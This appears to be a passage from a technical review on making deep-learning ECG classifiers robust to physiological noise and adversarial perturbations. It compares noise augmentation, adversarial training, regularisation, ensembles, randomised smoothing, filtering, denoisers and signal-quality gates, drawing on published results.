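Noise augmentation changes one step of ordinary training. For each recording, the program picks a random stretch of noise, scales it to a chosen SNR, adds it and keeps the original label. It then calculates the loss and adjusts the weights as usual. Over many rounds, this searches for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ average over n from D of L(f_θ(x + n), y) ]

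Adversarial training replaces the inner average with a maximum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |nₜ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + n), y) ]

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a deep network, so the program approximates it. For each batch of recordings, it runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights, adds the resulting perturbations and updates the weights, often using an equal mix of perturbed and clean recordings. The next batch gets new perturbations because the weights have changed. With these extra gradient calculations, adversarial training on CPSC 2018 took Ma and Liang 12 hours, compared with about 2 hours for ordinary training.

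A linear classifier shows why the two methods might transfer differently. Suppose it computes the score w·x + b, and its loss is the squared difference between that score and a target. If the added noise consists of independent values with standard deviation σ, the average loss on the noisy copies is

(loss on the clean recording) + σ²‖w‖²

Noise augmentation favours smaller weights. If the weights shrink while the scores stay about the same, the decision boundary moves further from the inputs, which also helps against adversarial attacks.

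Physiological noise, by contrast, is concentrated in some directions. For any zero-mean noise, the extra term is the average of (w·n)², which is large only where the noise overlaps with the weights. Training on muscle artefact makes the network less sensitive to fast ripples, but does little to reduce its sensitivity to the slower ones that SAP uses.

In adversarial training, the worst perturbation within the limit ε moves the linear score by ε·Σ|wₜ|. Every weight adds to this sum, so the network has to become less sensitive in every direction. If it resisted all perturbations up to ε, it would also resist any physiological noise that never exceeded ε. But muscle artefact can easily be ten times as strong as the limit Han and colleagues set for their attack, and training within such a limit does not directly control how the network responds to anything larger.

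### A link in theory and a test on photographs

Ford and colleagues traced both adversarial examples and errors in random noise to a decision boundary that lies too close to the data. Their formula for the distance to that boundary implies that the two kinds of robustness improve together, but by very unequal amounts. If noise augmentation cuts the error rate in noise from 1% to 0.1%, the distance grows by only a third, from 2.33σ to 3.09σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If adversarial training instead doubles the distance, the error rate in the same noise falls from 1% to less than two in a million.

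In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) concluded that the two are independent. They trained networks to classify photographs as birds, dogs, insects, primates or fish, and measured robustness as accuracy on disturbed images divided by accuracy on clean ones. Training on ten common disturbances raised the average score for those disturbances from 0.85 to 0.97, but the score under a white-box PGD attack was 0.01, compared with 0.00 for ordinary training. Adversarial training with PGD raised the score under attack to 0.42 but left the average for the ten common disturbances at 0.85.

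That unchanged average conceals large changes in both directions:

| Disturbance | Ordinary training | Adversarial training (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| periodic interference | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| shifted position | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| loss of contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| average of all ten | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ford's formula is about Gaussian noise, and adversarial training did make Laugros's networks much more robust to Gaussian noise. The formula does not cover shifting a photograph or reducing its contrast.

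The two groups also measured adversarial robustness differently. Ford and colleagues estimated the distance to the nearest error, while Laugros and colleagues counted errors under attacks of fixed sizes. If the nearest error is at a tenth of the attack's size, moving it a third further away will not change the count. Laugros and colleagues could therefore have missed the small benefit that the formula predicts from noise augmentation.

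For ECGs, the results for Gaussian noise and periodic interference are more relevant than the average, because most physiological noise is additive. They suggest that adversarial training protects against noise more than training on noise protects against adversarial perturbations.

### Noise augmentation on ECGs

Venton and colleagues had already found that training on noisy ECGs recovered most of the performance lost to noise. In a much larger study, *Detection of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from single-lead electrocardiography*, Khunte, Sangha and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks with synthetic noise and tested them with recorded noise. The networks were trained to detect weak pumping by the heart's main chamber. This is not an arrhythmia, and doctors normally diagnose it with ultrasound, so the size of the benefit may differ for rhythm tasks.

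The team had 385,601 ECGs from 116,210 patients and used only lead I, the lead that most wearable devices record. One network had ordinary training. The other also trained on copies with Gaussian noise in one of four frequency bands between 3 and 150 Hz. On clean test recordings, both had an AUC of 0.90, so the augmentation cost nothing there. The team then added PhysioNet's recorded noise, and noise extracted from a handheld device:

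| Recorded noise | Ordinary training (AUC) | Noise augmentation (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| electrode motion | 0.79–0.86 | 0.86–0.89 |
| muscle artefact | 0.81–0.86 | 0.87–0.89 |
| baseline wander | 0.80–0.86 | 0.88–0.89 |
| handheld device | 0.72–0.83 | 0.87–0.89 |

The ranges cover SNRs from 0.5 to 2.0, as plain ratios rather than decibels. These correspond to about −3 to 3 dB if they compare power, or −6 to 6 dB if they compare amplitude. The paper describes 0.5 as twice as much noise as signal but does not specify whether it compares power or amplitude.

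The difference is clearer at a fixed threshold. Khunte and colleagues set each network's threshold to find 90% of cases in clean validation data. With muscle artefact at the lowest SNR, the network with ordinary training wrongly flagged 79% of recordings without the condition, up from 31% on clean recordings. For the network trained with noise augmentation, this rate rose only from 32% to 39%.

The augmented network also did better under baseline wander, which was unlike its training noise because no training band went below 3 Hz. By contrast, Venton and Aston found that training on hospital noise did not help with ambulatory noise, or vice versa. Khunte's network had far more ECGs to learn from, and the four frequency bands may have given it more varied examples. Khunte's team did not test either network against an adversarial attack.

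### Penalising sensitivity directly

A developer can also reduce a network's sensitivity without generating any disturbed recordings. Ma and Liang's noise-to-signal regularisation adds a penalty to the loss. It relies on the fact that, with common activation functions, a convolutional network is linear in a small region around each recording. Within that region, the score for the correct class is

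z = w·x + b

where w and b depend on the region. A disturbance that changes no sample by more than ε can change the score by at most ε·Σ|wₜ|. Dividing by the size of the score gives an upper limit on the noise-to-signal ratio:

R = ε·Σ|wₜ| / |z|

Training adds β·log(R + 1) to the loss for recordings that the network classifies correctly, where β sets the strength of the penalty. A further term keeps the correct class's score well above the others, because the ratio covers only the correct class and an attacker can also succeed by raising a wrong class's score.

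Ma and Liang compared this penalty with adversarial training, using the networks described earlier. The table gives accuracies. The PGD limit is 0.05 for MIT-BIH and 0.01 for CPSC 2018, and the white noise limits are 0.3 and 0.2:

| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH | ordinary | 93.8% | 1.6% | 74.3% |
| | adversarial, limit 0.1 | 91.2% | 82.7% | 89.2% |
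| | noise-to-signal penalty | 93.3% | 86.0% | 72.5% |
| CPSC 2018 | ordinary | 79.6% | 0.4% | 63.3% |
| | adversarial, limit 0.01 | 82.7% | 63.6% | 74.4% |
| | adversarial, limit 0.05 | 73.1% | 57.3% | 55.8% |
| | noise-to-signal penalty | 83.3% | 67.3% | 80.9% |

Ma and Liang's results are the most direct evidence of transfer on ECGs. With a well-chosen limit, adversarial training raised accuracy in strong white noise by 15 percentage points on MIT-BIH and 11 on CPSC 2018. They stress the opposite in their discussion, because on MIT-BIH the network with ordinary training did slightly better in weak white noise, and on CPSC 2018 the adversarially trained networks did worse than those trained with a penalty.

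The benefit reverses when the perturbation limit is too large. On CPSC 2018, adversarial training with a limit of 0.05 made the network less accurate on recordings with white noise than ordinary training did. Ma and Liang suggest that large perturbations push some training recordings across the true boundary between diagnoses, so the network learns from wrong labels.

The noise-to-signal penalty protected both networks against PGD, but it helped against white noise only on CPSC 2018. A training method that protects against attacks therefore does not necessarily protect against noise. The CPSC figures come from 450 test recordings, so each has a standard error of about two percentage points, which is too small to explain the main differences.

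Ma and Liang also tested Jacobian regularisation, which penalises the squares of the rates at which the outputs change with each input sample. For a linear classifier, this is the same quantity, ‖w‖², that Gaussian noise augmentation penalises, so it should help with white noise. On MIT-BIH, it raised accuracy under white noise at 0.3 to 85.7%, but lowered clean accuracy to 88.5%. In Ma and Liang's earlier work on CPSC 2018, a network with this penalty kept more than 70% accuracy even at a white noise limit of 0.6.

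### Adversarial distillation

Distillation trains two networks of the same design. The first learns from the usual labels, and the second learns from the first's output probabilities, such as 80% atrial fibrillation and 15% other rhythm, which are called "soft" labels. Dividing the first network's scores by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities makes the labels softer, meaning more evenly spread across the classes.

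Shao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*, added SAP examples to the training of both networks. They used the CinC 2017 recordings and a 13-layer convolutional network. Each defence faced SAP perturbations computed on an undefended network, and then perturbations computed on the defended network itself:

| Defence | Attack on undefended network | Attack on defended network |
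|---|---|---|
| none | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 76.8% | 42.2% |
| distillation alone | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| noise-to-signal penalty | 83.6% | 73.4% |
| adversarial training | 85.5% | 80.4% |
| adversarial distillation | 86.3% | 82.7% |

The figures are accuracies, averaged over five trained networks. Distillation alone and Jacobian regularisation looked useful until the attacker targeted the defended network. Adversarial distillation still protected the network in that case, but most of the protection came from the adversarial examples, since distillation added only about two percentage points to adversarial training. The losses that Shao and colleagues report imply a clean accuracy of 86% to 87% with or without a defence, so the defences did not visibly reduce it.

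All of these accuracies may be too high. The team duplicated the noisy and atrial fibrillation recordings to balance the classes before splitting the data into training and test sets, so copies of one recording could end up in both. The ranking of the defences is probably more reliable than the percentages, because all the defences used the same data.

### Ensembles that disagree under attack

Wiedeman and Wang tried to make errors recognisable instead of preventing them. They trained several networks and averaged their outputs. When an attack fools one network but not another, the disagreement can serve as a warning. But networks trained in the ordinary way often learn the same features, so one perturbation can fool them all.

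The team used two methods to make the networks differ. In feature decorrelation, a linear regression predicts one network's final features from another's during training, and the loss penalises a good fit. If the regression leaves a squared error of SS_res out of a total variation of SS_total, the penalty is

log(SS_total) − log(SS_res)

In frequency partitioning, filters divide each ECG into parts that add up to the original, and each network receives only one part.

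The ensemble's uncertainty is the entropy of its average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is high when the networks are individually confident but disagree. "Uncertainty accuracy" in the table is the share of recordings on which the ensemble was either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, averaged over all thresholds for counting a prediction as certain. The PGD limits, 50 for CinC 2017 and 0.05 for CPSC 2018, are on different scales.

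| Dataset | Ensemble | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Uncertainty accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CinC 2017 | ordinary | 83.8% | 2.8% | 17.5% |
| | decorrelated and partitioned | 85.6% | 5.6% | 67.7% |
| | adversarially trained | 83.4% | 53.3% | 57.2% |
| CPSC 2018 | ordinary | 80.3% | 13.5% | 32.8% |
| | decorrelated and partitioned | 80.3% | 8.8% | 61.8% |
| | adversarially trained | 58.4% | 21.8% | 60.0% |

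The decorrelated and partitioned ensemble still gave wrong diagnoses under strong attacks, but a program could have referred many of them to a doctor. Its accuracy on clean recordings did not fall, but it flagged more correct diagnoses as uncertain than the ordinary ensemble did. Its uncertainty accuracy on clean CPSC recordings was 71.5%, compared with 77.9% for the ordinary ensemble.

Adversarial training lowered the CPSC ensemble's clean accuracy by 22 percentage points, which Wiedeman and Wang attribute to their networks' limited capacity. The limit on perturbation size used in training may also matter, since Ma and Liang's network gained three points at its best limit but lost about 17 when they raised the limit to 0.1.

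Wiedeman and Wang expect their method to help with noise too, but left testing this to future work. It is plausible for muscle artefact, because a network that received mostly low frequencies would be disturbed less than the others, and the disagreement between the networks might reveal the artefact.

### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing turns robustness to random noise into a guarantee against attacks. The program makes many copies of a recording, adds different Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common diagnosis. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets that diagnosis, and p is above half, no perturbation with a norm below

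σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the outcome of the vote. This is Ford's distance formula, with p in place of 1 minus the error rate, but here it holds for a boundary of any shape, because it describes the vote and not the original network. In practice the program estimates p from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee comes with a small chance of being wrong. Developers usually train the network on Gaussian noise as well, to keep p high.

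For ECGs, the guarantee is small. With σ = 50 µV and p = 99%, it covers perturbations with a norm of up to 116 µV. A perturbation that changes each of 9,000 samples by 10 µV has a norm of about 949 µV, and covering it at the same p would require a σ of about 408 µV. For a signal of 200 µV RMS, that much noise gives an SNR of about −6 dB, and the network would need to give the same diagnosis on 99% of the noisy copies.

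Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, compared randomised smoothing with other defences on PTB-XL. Under the SAP attack, the F1 score was 0.532 with ordinary training, 0.632 with randomised smoothing and 0.712 with adversarial training on SAP examples. All three scored about 0.80 on clean recordings. Random noise gave some protection, but less than training on the attack.

Jia and Liao's method, CPR, uses one encoder for the P wave, QRS complex and T wave and another for the background. It also scored 0.632 under SAP, with a clean score of 0.793. They say this matches the "certified robustness" of randomised smoothing, but they report only scores under attack and no certified distances. Their proof covers a simplified linear encoder and perturbations that leave the heart's waves untouched, whereas SAP and muscle artefact both alter those waves. The preprint also cites the SAP paper under a wrong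 title, and its results need replication before anyone relies on them.

### Other recent designs

A model can also appear robust because the attack used to test it was weak. Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification*, present CASLCNet, which combines adversarial training with a different kind of unit in its final layers. Each unit outputs the largest difference between its inputs and a stored list of numbers, plus a constant, so its output cannot change by more than the largest change in any input. The earlier convolutional layers have no such limit, so the whole network has no robustness guarantee.

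On CPSC 2018, CASLCNet kept 84.9% accuracy under PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.01, and 74.7% with a limit of 0.1. But another gradient attack, which adds momentum to its steps, cut accuracy to 61.3% with a limit of 0.01. Those perturbations were within PGD's limit too, so PGD evidently failed to find the worst ones, and CASLCNet's accuracy under the strongest attack at 0.01 is at most 61.3%.

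*Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) uses adversarial training on children's ECGs and aims to help hospitals that have few recordings. Each training round selects the 30% of training ECGs for which the network's predictions are least certain and perturbs their compressed representations. With 10% of the training data, this raised the AUC for moderate dysfunction in children with pacemakers from 0.64 to 0.73, while perturbing the ECGs directly gave 0.68. The test recordings had no added noise or adversarial perturbations, so "robust" here means that the network performed better with scarce data.

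### What transfer to muscle artefact would require

None of these studies tested a defence against both an attack and recorded muscle artefact:

| Defence | Attack | Recorded muscle artefact |
|---|---|---|
| noise augmentation | no | yes |
| adversarial training of arrhythmia classifiers | yes | no, white noise only |
| noise-to-signal and Jacobian penalties | yes | no, white noise only |
| adversarial distillation | yes | no |
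| decorrelated and partitioned ensemble | yes | no |
| randomised smoothing, CPR | yes | no |
| CASLCNet | yes | no, white noise only |
| adversarial training on children's ECGs | no | no |

Training on white noise is only a partial substitute for training on physiological noise, because a network can resist much of the white noise by ignoring high frequencies. Ignoring them would also help against the higher-frequency part of muscle artefact, but not against the part that overlaps the QRS complex in frequency, and it would hardly help against electrode motion.

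Adversarial training might even make slow disturbances more harmful. In Laugros's tests it reduced robustness to changes in brightness and contrast, which alter a photograph broadly rather than in its fine detail. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that attacks on an adversarially trained image network shifted to low frequencies. The nearest ECG equivalent of a brightness or contrast change is baseline wander. If ECG networks behave the same way, adversarial training would help most with muscle artefact and could leave a network more sensitive to baseline wander.

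## Filtering, denoising and rejecting poor recordings

A developer can also clean or screen the network's input without changing the network. A filter weakens unwanted frequencies, a learned denoiser tries to reconstruct the clean trace, and a signal-quality gate rejects or flags recordings that are too noisy to classify. Each helps with some physiological noise, but a smooth adversarial perturbation can get past all three. A gate may also discard recordings because they contain an arrhythmia.

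### What a band-pass filter removes

A band-pass filter keeps the frequencies between two cut-offs. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) uses a typical band, 0.5 to 40 Hz. The lower cut-off removes most baseline wander, and the upper one removes mains hum and much of the muscle artefact.

The filter multiplies whatever it finds at each frequency f by a fixed factor H(f):

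Y(f) = H(f) · (X(f) + N(f))

where X is the heartbeat, N is the noise and Y is the output. At 30 Hz, the QRS complex and the muscle artefact shrink by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not change. Suppose muscle artefact has equal power at all frequencies from 20 to 250 Hz. A cut-off at 40 Hz removes 91% of that power, which raises the SNR by about 10 dB. The remaining 9% lies between 20 and 40 Hz, where the QRS complex also has energy, and no choice of H removes it without flattening the QRS complex too. Electrode motion artefact, at 1 to 10 Hz, passes through almost unchanged.

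The delta wave is the target in the Wolff-Parkinson-White study. It is a slurred start to the QRS complex that appears when an extra pathway activates the ventricles early. The filter blunts this wave because part of its energy lies above 40 Hz. A higher cut-off would preserve more of it but also let in much more muscle and mains noise.

Studies disagree on whether filtering helps a deep network. *Exploring Best Practices for ECG Pre-Processing in Machine Learning* (2023) compared three band-pass methods with raw data and found no significant difference in F1 score. In the Wolff-Parkinson-White study, filtering helped in all three trial comparisons. This may be because the 2023 study used large, carefully curated datasets, while the other combined sources with very different amounts of mains noise. A network can learn to ignore noise that is common in its training data, but the convolutional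 networks in *TRACE* were trained on data filtered to remove drift, and they failed badly when drift was present.

### How a filter can shift the ST segment

A filter that runs while the device is recording also delays or advances each frequency by a different amount. A simple (first-order) high-pass filter with cut-off f_c advances a component of frequency f by a phase angle of arctan(f_c/f). With a cut-off of 0.5 Hz, a 1 Hz component appears 74 milliseconds early and a 5 Hz component only 3 milliseconds early. These unequal shifts distort the waveform, especially in slow parts of the trace such as the ST segment.

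Buendía-Fuentes, Arnau-Vives and colleagues (2012), in *High-Bandpass Filters in Electrocardiography*, recorded 45 patients without symptoms on the same machine, using several filter settings. With a 0.5 Hz cut-off in real-time mode, 42 showed clinically significant ST changes. In the most affected leads, the trace moved by an average of 3 mm, or 0.3 mV at the usual scale. The usual threshold for ST elevation is 0.1 mV, so the filter alone could make a recording falsely indicate an emergency.

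The distortion disappeared when the machine processed the stored recording. Software can run the filter forwards and then backwards, so that the second pass cancels the time shifts of the first. The backward pass needs signal that the device has not yet recorded, so this method adds a delay. Live monitoring can instead use a much lower cut-off. *Digital DC-Reconstruction of AC-Coupled Electrophysiological Signals with a Single Inverting Filter* notes that American and European standards suggest 0.05 Hz, or an equivalent filter without the uneven time shifts. But a 0.05 Hz filter keeps 98% of the amplitude of breathing drift at 0.25 Hz.

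Classifier studies often filter recordings both forward and backward in time, as *A lightweight hybrid framework integrating convolutional neural networks and fast Fourier transform* does. If a developer then installs the network in a live monitor with a one-way filter, the network will receive ST segments with a shape that was absent from its training data. Atrial fibrillation detection should be less affected, because the filter barely changes the RR intervals.

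### Learned denoisers

A learned denoiser is a network whose output is another ECG. Developers usually train it on pairs, each a clean recording x and a noisy copy y = x + n. The denoiser turns y into an estimate x̂, and training reduces the mean squared error:

(1/T) · Σ (x̂ₜ − xₜ)²

where T is the number of samples. After training, the denoiser needs only the noisy recording.

The recordings used as clean training targets usually contain some noise, and Morel and colleagues point out that the denoiser learns to reproduce it. In *A Generative Adversarial Approach To ECG Synthesis And Denoising*, Antczak (2020) instead trained a denoiser with artificial ECGs from a generative network.

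Squared error also pulls uncertain beats towards the most common shape. Suppose an electrode jolt hides a beat, and 95% of the training beats that looked like this were normal while 5% were ventricular. The output with the lowest expected error is their average,

x̂ = 0.95 × (normal beat) + 0.05 × (ventricular beat)

which looks almost normal even when the real beat was ventricular. A generative denoiser that draws one plausible trace would avoid the blend, but if it had learned the same odds, it would draw a normal beat 95% of the time. In both cases the output hides the doubt, and a classifier receives a clean-looking normal beat.

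Denoisers can miss or distort signs of arrhythmia. *Blind ECG Restoration by Operational Cycle-GANs* (2022) includes traces where the denoiser failed to restore low arrhythmia peaks and others where it overcorrected. In tests of *TFCDiff* (2025) on atrial fibrillation and premature ventricular beats, the overall structure survived, but extreme noise distorted the f waves.

Denoisers can preserve rhythms that are missing from their training data. Lim, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal*, built one to remove the effect of chest compressions, so that a defibrillator can read the rhythm without a pause in compressions. Its training data contained no ventricular tachycardia, yet the defibrillator's software recognised 94.6% of the denoised ventricular tachycardia segments. The training data did include ventricular fibrillation,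 another dangerous rhythm.

Lim and colleagues then passed each result to a second denoiser biased towards either shockable or non-shockable rhythms, and called the recording indeterminate if the two stages disagreed. This left 3.6% indeterminate, compared with 27% to 30% in two commercial systems. However, the commercial figures come from real cardiac arrests, whereas Lim and colleagues mixed ECGs with compression noise at a single SNR of −3 dB.

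### Waveform error and diagnosis

A denoiser can score well on waveform error and still remove features that a diagnosis depends on. If a P wave is a triangle 100 µV high and 0.1 seconds wide, occurring once a second, deleting every P wave adds an RMS error of only about 18 µV. For a signal of 200 µV RMS, the output would have an SNR of about 21 dB, better than the average hospital recording in Venton and Aston's data.

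*Enhancing AI-Based ECG Delineation with Deep Learning Denoising Techniques* (2026) reports that classical filters sometimes scored higher on waveform measures without consistently making the waves easier for software to locate. Learned denoisers often did better at that task, although their output looked less smooth.

Morel and colleagues measured the effect on diagnosis. They added all their noise types to PTB-XL at a combined SNR of about −1.5 dB and gave the results to a classifier:

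| Classifier's training data | Test recordings | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 0.925 |
| clean | noisy | 0.879 |
| clean | denoised | 0.909 |
| noisy | noisy | 0.923 |

The best denoiser tested recovered about two-thirds of the performance lost to noise, while noise augmentation recovered nearly all of it. The comparison is biased towards augmentation because the training and test noise were of the same kind and strength. A practical advantage of denoising is that one model can serve several classifiers.

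Results depend heavily on the denoiser. In the same test, an older convolutional autoencoder produced a lower AUC than the untreated noisy recordings in all five groups of diagnoses. For conduction disturbances, which alter the QRS complex, the AUC fell from 0.903 to 0.860. Morel and colleagues warn that denoisers can smooth away sharp QRS features.

Denoising mainly reduced false alarms. Noise lowered one classifier's specificity from 0.863 to 0.697, and the denoiser that gave the best sensitivity raised specificity to 0.839. Sensitivity rose from 0.815 to 0.852 under noise, then fell to 0.808 after denoising. The five groups do not include atrial fibrillation or premature beats, so the benefit for arrhythmia detection remains uncertain.

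### Estimating when a restoration has failed

Kamel and Nadeem (2026), in *TrustFlow-ECG*, added a second network that estimates how far to trust each restored trace. They used ten-second pieces of MIT-BIH recordings, with recorded noise and synthetic mains hum at 0 to 20 dB. During training, where the clean trace is available, they defined the risk of a restoration as

r = RMSE + 0.5·D + 0.1·(1 − F1) + 0.01·min(e, 30)

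RMSE is the root-mean-square waveform error, D is the average error in the steps between neighbouring samples, F1 measures how well the restored trace preserves the R peaks, and e is the heart-rate error in beats per minute. The second network learns to predict r from the noisy trace, the restored trace and the difference between them.

The restored trace alone predicted its own reliability poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.32 with the true risk, compared with 0.75 for the noisy trace and 0.86 for all three inputs together. This fits the concern about normal-looking restorations, because a failed restoration can look as convincing as a good one.

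Kamel and Nadeem then kept only the pieces with the lowest predicted risk:

| Pieces kept | RMSE | R-peak F1 | Heart-rate error (beats per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.185 | 0.878 | 6.26 |
| 90% | 0.153 | 0.904 | 5.40 |
| 80% | 0.135 | 0.918 | 4.88 |
| 70% | 0.117 | 0.929 | 4.35 |

The ranking also worked on PTB-XL without retraining, though less well, with a correlation of 0.75. Keeping 80% of those pieces lowered the heart-rate error from 10.48 to 9.34 beats per minute.

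Kamel and Nadeem evaluated waveforms and heart rate but did not test arrhythmia labels. If a restoration turns a ventricular beat into a normal one without moving its R peak, the last two terms of the formula stay at zero. A low predicted risk therefore does not guarantee that the beat kept its class.

### Coverage and error in a signal-quality gate

A signal-quality gate scores each recording and accepts those whose scores pass a threshold. Coverage is the share of recordings accepted. A stricter threshold usually lowers the error rate among accepted recordings, as in the table above, but leaves more patients without an answer.

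Simple quality checks accept or reject a recording using statistics of the trace, such as kurtosis. Kurtosis is high for a mostly flat signal with a few tall spikes, such as a clean ECG, and about 3 for Gaussian noise. A common rule accepts recordings with a kurtosis above 5. *Robustness of electrocardiogram signal quality indices* (Rahman, Karmakar and colleagues, 2022) tested five such measures on six datasets and found that their performance varied considerably, because a fixed threshold that suits one dataset may not suit another.

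*Diffusion-Based Electrocardiography Noise Quantification via Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that a classifier separating atrial fibrillation from normal rhythm was less accurate on recordings that scored lower for quality. If atrial fibrillation itself lowers the score, that could explain part of the difference in accuracy.

The CinC 2017 contest made "noisy" one of its four classes, so the classifier itself had to screen out poor recordings. In the final labels, 279 of the 8,528 public recordings (3.3%) are noisy, which gives a network few examples of noise to learn from. Each recording also has only one label, so an unreadable trace from a patient in atrial fibrillation can't be labelled as both.

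A separate filter, trained only on acceptable recordings, can reject those that look different. *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters* (Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) compared six of these anomaly filters, all small enough for a wearable device. The best overall, Deep SVDD, maps ordinary recordings close to a central point and uses the squared distance from that point as its anomaly score. It detected unreadable recordings from everyday life with an AUC of 0.992. It detected diseases absent from its training data much less well, with AUCs from 0.68 to 0.80.

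The team then placed the filter before a PTB-XL classifier, added strong electrode motion noise to about 16.5% of the recordings, and left one disease group out of training. The filter raised accuracy by up to 21 percentage points, with the best results when it rejected 20% to 40% of recordings. However, a rejection counted as correct if the recording was noisy or showed the unseen disease. When heart attacks were the unseen disease, rejecting a recording of one improved the score, which is reasonable only if someone reads the rejected recordings.

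### Arrhythmias rejected as noise

Quality checks that reject poor recordings often learn what a good ECG looks like from regular, similar beats, so they can mistake an arrhythmia for noise. *Normal ranges for fetal electrocardiogram values for the healthy fetus*, a study protocol, scores the quality of fetal ECGs by how similar the beats are, and predicts that this will misclassify some arrhythmias as poor signal.

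Mao, Weisbjerg and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment*, tested a convolutional quality model on several databases. It called 98.2% of the signal clean in three recordings of normal rhythm, but only 76.9% in the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia database. That database contains some real noise, so this gap alone does not show that the model rejected arrhythmias. A comparison within the Chapman-Shaoxing database, whose recordings Mao and colleagues treat as clean, is stronger evidence:

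| Rhythm | Recordings | Called clean |
|---|---|---|
| slow but otherwise normal | 3,889 | 92.7% |
| normal | 1,826 | 91.0% |
| atrial fibrillation | 1,780 | 65.8% |
| atrial flutter | 445 | 62.9% |
| supraventricular tachycardia | 587 | 58.8% |

The model tolerated a slow heart rate but often rejected abnormal waveform shapes. Its training data came mostly from people with atrial fibrillation, so a lack of such patients does not explain the rejections. The training labels may be partly responsible, because they came from software that used rules and template matching, which compares each beat with a typical one. Mao and colleagues did this work in 2022, and newer models may do better.

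Suppose 1,000 people take a screening test, 20 of them in atrial fibrillation and the rest in normal rhythm. At these rates, the gate would reject about 7 of the 20 and 88 of the others. Even a perfect classifier could then find only 13 cases, though its accuracy on accepted recordings would be 100%. Atrial fibrillation would be about five times as common among the rejected recordings as among the accepted ones. Treating a recording rejected as too noisy as a negative result would therefore be dangerous, and repeating the recording may not help if the rhythm caused the rejection.

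*Identification of Transient Noise to Reduce False Detections* cites earlier work that concluded quality assessment should depend on the rhythm. Its own method assesses individual beats, so a brief disturbance does not require rejecting the whole recording.

### What an attacker can get past

A 0.5 to 40 Hz filter keeps most of SAP's energy, which lies mainly below 20 Hz. It may blunt the sharp corners of an ordinary PGD perturbation, but an attacker who knows the filter can allow for it. If h is the filter or denoiser, q the quality score and t the gate's threshold, the attacker looks for the n that solves

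maximise L(f(h(x + n)), y), with |nₜ| ≤ ε and q(x + n) ≥ t

A filter consists of multiplications and additions, so the gradient passes through it easily.

Chen and colleagues designed their recording-time perturbations around one filter, then tried a different one. Average success rates changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Both filters removed only slow drift and mains hum, so the test does not cover a filter with a 0.5 to 40 Hz passband.

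Jia and Liao compared defences against SAP on PTB-XL, though their results still need replication. Smoothing the input with a median filter gave an F1 score of 0.541, close to the 0.532 with no defence, while a learned denoiser lowered the score to 0.384. Jia and Liao argue that such denoisers preserve smooth adversarial features, which would explain why the denoiser did not help but not why it lowered the score.

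In image research, a defence's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. Some defences, such as DiffPure, use a generative model to clean an image before classification. *ADBM* (2024) reports that accuracy with DiffPure was 78.3% under one attack but 60.8% under a PGD attack that averaged its gradient over the defence's random choices. *Keep It Real* (2025) criticises the developers of an improved defence for testing it only against the attack that had broken its predecessor.

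A quality gate is also unlikely to stop a small perturbation. The attack by Han and colleagues probably left recordings with an SNR of at least 26 dB, so a gate that accepts ordinary noise at 15 dB would probably accept them too. Rejecting uncertain predictions may also fail, because networks in an ensemble often share weaknesses, as Wiedeman and Wang found.

An attacker can also target the step that rejects noisy recordings. Chen and colleagues used their smoothness measure to make the CinC 2017 network assign a rhythm of their choice to all 220 noisy recordings they tried. They also made it label all 1,080 recordings from the three rhythm classes "noisy". An attacker who wants to delay a diagnosis could use the second attack to get a readable recording of atrial fibrillation rejected.

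## What a robustness evaluation should measure

A robustness evaluation should show which mistakes a classifier makes under each disturbance, how often it makes them, and whether a doctor reading the same trace would have avoided them. Most published tests report one score for each kind or level of noise. That score can be too high if the test data resemble the training data, and two classifiers can get the same score while misclassifying different patients' ECGs.

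### Separate patients and separate noise

No patient should contribute beats to both the training and the test data, because a network can learn the usual shape of one person's beats. DeepArrhythmia's tests showed how much such overlap can inflate a result.

A paper's stated data split is worth checking. Boulanger (2026), in *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight*, presents a classifier that combines the ECG with an accelerometer, and says that each of the 48 MIT-BIH recordings was in only one of the training, validation and test sets. But these sets have 76,938, 16,487 and 16,487 beats, which is 70%, 15% and 15% of the total to the nearest beat. A recording has about 2,300 beats on average, so a split by whole recordings would be very unlikely to match those percentages so closely. The program may have split individual beats at random, in which case the reported accuracy of 99.5% at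 the lowest noise level is probably too high.

The noise recordings used for training and testing need to be separate too. Lim, Hicks and colleagues (2026) built networks that determine, while a rescuer is still compressing the chest, whether a defibrillator should give a shock (*Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel*). The compressions shake the electrodes, which adds noise to the ECG. They trained and validated the networks on 146 public recordings and tested them on 464 other people. They split 40 recordings of compression artefact, each from a different patient, into 32 for training, four for validation and four for testing. For muscle artefact, electrode motion artefact and baseline wander, they trained on the first half of each PhysioNet noise record and tested on the second half.

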